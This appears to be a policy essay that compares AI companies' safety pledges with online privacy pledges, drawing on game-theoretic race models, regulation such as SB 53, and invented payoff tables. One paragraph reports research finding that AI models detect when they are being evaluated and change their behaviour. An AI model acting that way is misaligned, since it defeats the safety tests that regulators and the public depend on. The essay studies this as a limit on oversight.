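The easiest claim to doubt is that nothing about AI stops the five conditions from having the same effect as they did in online privacy. AI companies differ from advertising networks on all five, and some of these differences make a pledge more likely to hold while others make it less likely.

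### What carelessness costs the company

Online tracking harms people a little at a time, and an advertising network suffers only if they find out and object. A dangerous AI model could harm many people at once, including the customers, staff and shareholders of the company that built it. That company therefore has a selfish reason for caution that an advertising network lacks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when this reason is strong enough. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either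 outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

So self-interest can lead firms to keep a safety pledge without government intervention, but only if they think the danger is large. Executives who wrongly think the danger is small will race. The firms in the model also ignore harm to other people, so they may accept a risk that the public would not.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people race even when they bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Every unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected a higher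 maximum to make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the result is tentative. Players in a game also have much less to lose than a chief executive.

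Business customers are another source of pressure. An advertising network's customers wanted tracking, whereas a travel agency that uses a chatbot doesn't want it to give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example in a model of one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not reflect the full benefit of safer AI. The model covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophes, and a travel agency has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same AI to design a weapon.

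In other respects, the harm from AI falls much as it did in online privacy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. They also put competition between developers among the five most severe risks of the next five years.

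AI pledges also differ from privacy pledges in when they burden a company. A promise not to track people reduces revenue every day, while a promise to pause AI development has almost no effect until a model reaches the limit, at which point the company may lose its place in the market. Several years without a broken promise are therefore weak evidence that a company would pause. The pressure not to pause may also grow. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

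### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders cannot see an advertising network's records or an AI company's unreleased models, so they rely heavily on what the company tells them. But an advertising network can find out whether it sells data, while an AI company may not know whether its model is dangerous. A test can show that a model is able to help someone make a weapon. If the model gives no useful help during the test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

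A safety test may not show how an AI model normally behaves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. By contrast, a privacy auditor with full access to a company's databases could usually find the information they needed.

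Technical monitoring also has limits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill.

The small number of leading AI developers makes oversight easier. A regulator could afford to put a resident inspector at each one, but could never do so for every website that tracks people.

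Employees of AI companies also speak out. Insiders said that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the threat to humanity, and within days the heads of rival companies said that development should slow down. In privacy, outside researchers made many of the comparable discoveries.

Inspectors and employees can tell whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, so a pledge to run them is easier to check than most privacy pledges. A pledge to release only safe models is harder to check than any privacy pledge, because even people inside the company may not know whether they have kept it.

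### Breaking and rewriting a promise

A company in either industry can change a pledge by editing a document on its own website. An old privacy promise still protects the data collected under it. But an AI company's promise about testing and release mainly concerns models that do not exist yet, so very little remains under the old terms once the company changes them.

On the other hand, people notice when AI companies change their promises. Google's 2016 change to its privacy policy went almost unreported for months, whereas critics published detailed comparisons when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This attention makes companies justify themselves, but it has not stopped them from weakening their promises.

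Penalties imposed after a company breaks the rules are also less useful against the worst AI risks. A company that sold data illegally can stop, delete what it holds and pay a fine. An AI company whose model helped cause a catastrophe could not undo the harm and probably could not pay for it. A fine larger than everything the company owns deters it no more than bankruptcy would. Somebody therefore has to check models for these risks before release.

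### A race with more rivals

Thousands of websites could never have negotiated a common promise directly, but the leading AI developers are few enough to meet in one room. Having few developers does not necessarily make AI development safe, however. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors and what they know about each other affect the danger.

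In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much it minds losing. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

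Suppose µ is 2, e is 1 (a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster), and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety level from 100 to 99 percent, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and this loss of half a point cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting its precautions, so the risk of disaster is zero.

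With five teams, the same cut still adds half a point to a team's chance of winning. But the team would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by only a fifth of a point. Every team therefore cuts its precautions until safety falls to 40 percent, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. At that level a win is worth only 0.4, so the extra half point of chance is also worth a fifth of a point, and a team gains nothing by cutting further.

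The formulas give these risks for the same values of µ and e:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. However, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. Less enmity always lowers the risk. With five uninformed teams, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

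Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge seems to conflict with the idea that promises last longer when others can check them. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The difference is that Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to each other. AI companies are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they release new models several times a year and watch each other closely. An inspector could also report whether a company had kept its safeguards in place without revealing how close its next model was to completion.

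### If one company slows down alone

AI companies often argue that if a careful company slows down, it only lets a careless one take the lead. This argument is stronger for AI than for privacy. A newspaper that stops tracking its readers makes them better off, though it may lose advertisers to competitors that continue. But if an AI company stops development, even its own customers are still exposed to a disaster at a rival.

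Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company's restraint achieves. In his model, three identical labs compete for a commercial prize, and faster research leaves less time to learn how to make models safe. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan took from another group's scenario for illustration. If one lab almost stops this research, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three labs must follow the same limit, it falls to 6 percent. One lab acting alone achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

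Restraint by one lab does some good in Gan's model, contrary to the strongest version of the companies' argument. But all the labs in the model are equally careful, whereas the companies' argument is about labs that differ in how careful they are. Rivals might also respond to restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, they do so after a small act of restraint if the prize is modest compared with what each lab would be worth without it. If those rivals were also reckless, a lab that slowed down alone could make things worse.

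Even if the companies are right, their argument supports a rule that binds everyone, which is much harder to agree on when governments are competing too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed measures ranging from an international ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to a general pause, which he thought would be the hardest to achieve. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

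*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of self-interest. In its model of two rival states, each state prefers to pause once it fears a catastrophe more than losing. If it fears losing more, it races even though it expects a race to end in catastrophe. In other cases, both states would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race.

A government that regulates only the AI models sold in its own country cannot protect its citizens from a catastrophe that starts abroad. Privacy regulators rarely faced this problem. The EU can fine an American website for tracking Europeans, and a website that ignores the EU's rules does not endanger people who never visit it.

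A common rule can also favour the companies that write it, as regulators feared Google's plan to remove cookies would favour Google. Amodei wanted the American government to exempt the leading AI companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that a small group of companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

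### Pledges with a punishment attached

A pledge may not need to bind every company if those that sign it can punish one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with an evolutionary model in which companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

In the model, two companies at a time race for a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions at every step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and, in the main example, moves one and a half times as fast. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the two companies earn more on average if both skip the precautions. Above 78 percent, safe companies become more common even without regulation. Between those figures, the two companies would do better if both were safe, but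 unsafe companies come to dominate.

Han and colleagues then let two companies pledge to be careful before they race. The pledge counts only if both agree to it. If a company signs and cheats, the other company or an outside institution slows it down, but a company that refuses to sign isn't punished. In much of the middle range, the most successful companies keep the pledge with anyone who signs, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses. Refusing then brings no advantage, because other companies aren't careful around one that hasn't signed. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some companies sign and cheat anyway.

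The signatories of the September 2026 accord have not agreed on a punishment for breaking it, and the model predicts cheating under those conditions. The offers to pause if everyone else does are closer to the successful strategy, but they also have no one to punish cheating.

Han and colleagues prefer pledges to blanket penalties because penalties would also discourage useful risks when the danger is low. Their preference depends on a model in which a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, and "social welfare" means the companies' average earnings. Those assumptions don't fit privacy or AI very well. When other people can be hurt, a company that honestly refuses to make a pledge may still need regulating.

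### Whether pledges delay a law or prepare for one

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that protective technology can influence regulation much as a pledge can, and that companies use it both to avoid existing laws and to shape future ones.

Their examples of avoidance come from data protection. In a 2018 deal, Google and Mastercard compared encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an ad online later bought something in a shop. Google said the encryption stopped either company from seeing the other's personal data. But Google still learned which ads worked, and companies can also argue that privacy laws do not cover encrypted data.

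Yew and Judge use AI safety as an example of how companies can shape future laws. In 2024, when California was considering an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic said the science of testing models was very new, which was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had suggested the year before that governments focus on developing such tests. Yew and Judge think these arguments steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They cite earlier work by Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" for the same purpose after a series of scandals in 2018.

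Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. That makes their argument fairer but harder to test, since a company that sincerely wanted better tests would behave much like one that wanted to delay a law. Anthropic may also have been right about the science, because it later had trouble interpreting its own biological tests.

Defenders of pledges reply that early promises make later legislation easier, and here AI has done better than privacy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which built on the kind of safety framework that several companies had already written. SB 53 took effect less than two and a half years after Anthropic published the first such framework. In privacy, more than a decade passed between Do Not Track and an opt-out signal that a state could enforce. Pledges can also outlast a change of government. Wang and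 colleagues point out that the White House commitments remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was repealed. Griffin herself called the commitments "a good, albeit small, first step".

However, a law based on a pledge can have the same weaknesses as the pledge, and SB 53 allows vague frameworks. The threat of further legislation also works differently in AI, because a serious accident could persuade Congress to act much faster than years of online tracking did. But that law would come too late for the people hurt in the accident.

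### The same pledge in three markets

A thought experiment can separate the effect of competition from that of who gets hurt. Suppose an AI company has promised to test every new model for three extra months before releasing it. The figures that follow are invented.

- **A monopolist** that breaks the promise gains $100 million from earlier sales.
- **One of two equal rivals** gains $400 million, because releasing early also lets it win $300 million of business from the other company, or avoid losing that much if the other releases early too.
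- **Rivals under a shared penalty** gain the same $400 million, but a regulator catches four out of five breaches and fines the offender $500 million, an expected fine of $400 million.

Skipping the tests creates a 5 percent chance of an accident. If the accident would cost the company $4 billion, its expected loss is $200 million. If most of the harm would fall on users and the company would lose only $800 million, its expected loss is $40 million. The table compares the gain from breaking the promise with the expected losses, including any fine.

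| | Gain from breaking the promise | Expected loss if the accident hurts the company | Expected loss if it mainly hurts users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | $100 million | $200 million, so it keeps the promise | $40 million, so it breaks the promise |
| Two equal rivals | $400 million | $200 million, so both break it | $40 million, so both break it |
| Rivals under a shared penalty | $400 million | $600 million, so both keep it | $440 million, so both keep it |

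A company breaks its promise because of competition when an accident would hurt the company itself, since a monopolist would keep the promise, but even a monopolist breaks it if an accident would mainly hurt users. Privacy was closer to the second case. Facebook began using Like-button data for ads when, on Srinivasan's account, it had no serious rival for users. A penalty works in both cases, but it has to apply to both companies. A company that faced the fine alone would keep its promise and lose $300 million of business to the other.

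Gan's model produces a similar result for a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. In it, two competing labs face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. By the same formulas, a lab with no rivals would choose the same pace as labs under the rule.

The privacy record applies most directly to AI promises where users would bear the harm and might not notice it, such as a promise not to exploit what people tell a chatbot. It is a weaker guide to promises about preventing catastrophes, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too. Whether a company keeps those promises depends largely on whether its executives believe the danger is real and whether they can trust their rivals to wait.
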